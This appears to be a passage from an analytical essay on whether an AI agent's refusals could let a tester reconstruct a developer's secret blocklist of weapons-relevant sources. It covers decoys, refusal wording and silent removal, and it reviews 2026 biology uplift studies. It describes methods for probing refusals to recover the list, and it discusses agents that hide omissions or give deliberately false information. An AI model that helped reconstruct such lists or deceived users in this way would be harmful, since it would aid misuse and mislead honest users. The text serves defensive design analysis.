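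The wording of refusals can also help reveal the list. If the agent said "malware" or "copyright" when those were the reasons and "not permitted" only for listed sites, the member could discard all 998 ordinary refusals at once. Using the same message for every refusal hides the listed sites among the ordinary ones. But honest users then can't tell whether a site could harm their computer or just contains film spoilers, and the owner of a wrongly listed site has less information on which to base a complaint.

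### Random refusals and fixed decoys

The club might try to hide its list by having the agent refuse some unlisted sites at random. Suppose the agent refused 1% of requests for unlisted sites, with a fresh random draw at every attempt. A member who requested each refused site again would be left with the 200 real entries and about ten others, and a third attempt would probably remove those ten. Raising the random rate does not help much. If the agent refused half of all harmless requests, ten attempts per site would still leave only the 200 entries and about 97 others, and the agent would be nearly useless to everyone else.

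A fixed set of decoys avoids this problem. Suppose the club chooses 1,800 harmless sites once, and the agent always refuses those and no other harmless sites. The member finds 2,000 refused sites, 10% of them real, and gets the same result even after asking a thousand more times.

The cost falls on honest members, who permanently lose 1.8% of the harmless sites. This sounds small, but an agent may open many pages for one task. If it needs 50 different harmless sites chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one decoy is

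1 − (98,000 ÷ 99,800)⁵⁰ ≈ 60%.

Stronger protection requires many more decoys. The club would need 19,800, about a fifth of all the harmless sites, to bring the share of real entries down to 1%.

The club also has to add decoys whenever it adds real entries. If it adds five spoiler sites on a Monday and no decoys, anyone who tested the agent on Sunday can pick out the five by testing it again. To keep the proportion the same, the club would have to add 45 decoys at the same time. If a second club used the same 200 real entries but chose its own 1,800 decoys at random, only about 32 decoys would be on both lists. Of the about 232 sites that both agents refused, 86% would be real entries. Developers who share a blocklist would therefore have to share the decoys too.

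The biggest weakness of decoys in this example is that a member can open the 2,000 sites in a browser and see which ones contain spoilers. Decoys protect a list only from people who can't judge the material for themselves. That might suit a list of weapons-relevant papers, since a novice may be unable to tell an important paper from an irrelevant one, while an expert who can tell has less need of the list. But convincing decoys would have to come from the same fields as the real entries, so the people who lost access to harmless papers would mostly be the biologists and chemists working in those fields.

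The extra diversions that Clayton suggested for BT's filter would have blocked nothing more, but an agent has to refuse its decoys outright.

### Source, content or silence

A developer has at least three ways to keep an agent away from dangerous material, and they differ in whom they burden.

| Design | What a tester can learn | Cost to honest users | What an outside auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
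| Refuse listed sources | Whether a particular address is probably on the list | They lose everything the entry covers, but can see that they have lost it | Individual addresses, one at a time |
| Refuse dangerous content | How the filter judges a text the tester already has | Harmless texts on a similar subject may trigger a refusal | Error rates on sample texts |
| Silently drop sources from search results | Little from one search, more by comparing search tools | Answers may be incomplete without any warning | Very little without the developer's records |

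Refusing by source is the design most likely to reveal a list, and how much it reveals depends on how broad each entry is. Suppose a journal's website has 20,000 articles and the developer is worried about five of them. If the agent refuses the whole site, a tester who picks an article from it at random has a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting one of the five. If the agent refuses only the five articles, each refusal identifies one of them. Narrow entries are much better for the journal's honest readers, but they make each refusal far more informative to a tester.

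Published papers are also easier to guess than most page addresses, since libraries and publishers catalogue them publicly. A developer that put individual papers on its blocklist would therefore have to rely more on limiting and monitoring queries, as SecureDNA does.

An agent that judges documents by their content needs no list of sources, so there is none to leak or reconstruct. It can also recognise a copy of a document at a new address. A tester has to find a text before learning whether the agent will refuse it. Because the agent may flag a textbook chapter for its vocabulary, a single refusal is weaker evidence that a text is relevant to weapons than an expert's decision to put it on a blocklist.

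A content filter classifies any document a tester shows it, including documents no analyst at the company has read. A tester can therefore use it to sort a large pile of documents, though less reliably than with a list, and can usually approximate the filter's rule after seeing enough of its decisions. It is safer for the agent to check the answer it is about to give than to check each document it reads, because a tester then learns little from a refusal about which document caused it.

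Silent removal is the hardest design to probe, because a tester has to know that a page exists to notice that it's missing. But the tester could search for a paper's exact title with both the agent and an ordinary search engine, then compare the results. Repeating this for many papers would gradually reveal the list, though with more errors than if the agent refused outright.

This secrecy also harms honest users without their knowledge. A scientist who asks for all the papers on a vaccine may get a list with three missing and have no reason to look further. If the agent adds that there are no other papers, it is lying in Biskup's sense. The owner of a wrongly listed site may never find out, much like the start-up that the German index kept out of search results. A permanent notice that some sources are excluded, along with a yearly count, would reduce the deception while revealing almost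 nothing about individual entries.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that plausible but wrong information may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt a determined person to look elsewhere. This is a fair point about refusals, but their study did not compare the two approaches experimentally. An agent that gave false information about dangerous biology would sometimes give it to a student or a safety officer, who might act on it in a laboratory.

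A developer worried mainly about revealing sources has good reason to judge content instead of keeping a list of addresses, and to word every refusal the same way. If it does keep a list, silently removing the listed sources reveals less than refusing to provide them. But users can't be expected to find mistakes in a list that is applied silently, so someone outside the company should be able to inspect the entries.

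### What the list would add

A list of weapons-relevant sources would be valuable because it is selective. The scientific literature is enormous, and a novice may not know which papers matter, which are out of date and which describe methods that never worked well. A developer's list would reflect the judgement of specialists who had read the candidates with misuse in mind. An honest expert would probably refuse to make that selection for a novice. The WMDP benchmark's withheld biology papers pose the same attention hazard.

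There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect. We can assume the sources are already findable, since an agent needs no instruction to avoid a document it can't reach. A reconstructed list would include harmless sites, because the agent may refuse some for ordinary reasons and the developer may add decoys or block sites out of caution. The earlier blocklists suggest that some entries would be mistakes or out of date, although a journal paper is much less likely to disappear than a website.

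A capable AI model can also find and rank scientific papers itself. A model with strong safeguards might decline to find or rank papers relevant to weapons. The agent's refusals could then leak part of a ranking that the model would not give directly. But a person using a model without such safeguards would gain little from the leak. The list's value should therefore be measured against the best help available elsewhere rather than against an unaided search.

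### Finding a source and using it

Two uplift studies from February 2026 offer some evidence on whether novices struggle more to find information or to use it. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers estimate that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The group with AI access did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

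The exception was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 0.582 on average and people with it scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that, because they provided the paper, participants had to read rather than search the literature. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on a task like this comes from finding the right source, and telling people which source to read could give them the same advantage. This result is the best available evidence that a list of sources could be a hazard.

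This is still weak support. No group attempted the task without the paper, so nobody knows how much the paper helped. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, which makes the scores on this task less reliable. Participants received one paper and knew it was the right one. A reconstructed list would give someone much weaker guidance, because perhaps one in six or ten of its refused sources would be real.

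Other results from the same study suggest that AI helped less by finding sources than by explaining concepts and correcting errors, which a list of sources can't do. When participants rated the kinds of help they got, 35% found explanations of concepts the most useful and 25% chose information retrieval. An analysis of their written responses found that AI greatly increased the correction of major errors but did not significantly change how often people did independent research. The researchers think error correction may explain the improvement better than information gathering does.

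In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and gave them tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Participants got no written procedures and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

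Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group first requested materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells evidently taught them things they could not easily get from text, and a list of papers would not have supplied those either.

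Almost everyone in the trial had access to plenty of information and still failed, which suggests that using it was the harder step. But the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of AI, because they had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and far fewer did. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

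The trial also did not give anyone a selected list of sources, so it can't show what a list would have added. Its participants were mostly undergraduates, who may have been too inexperienced to benefit from better papers. A list would probably be most useful to someone between novice and expert, such as a person trained in a neighbouring field who can carry out a procedure but does not know which one to choose. Neither study tested people like that.

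Both studies used AI models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. This could make a list either more or less useful. Better models can find good sources without the list, which makes it less useful. But they can also help a novice understand and apply a source, so someone who was stuck without the right paper might now get further once they have it.

An experiment with a harmless laboratory task could measure this. Researchers could give one group no pointers, a second group a list like the one a tester might reconstruct from refusals, with most entries irrelevant, and a third group only the right papers. Half of each group would have access to AI. The difference in results between the first two groups would show how much the reconstructed list helps a novice, and comparing participants with and without AI would show whether AI makes the list redundant.
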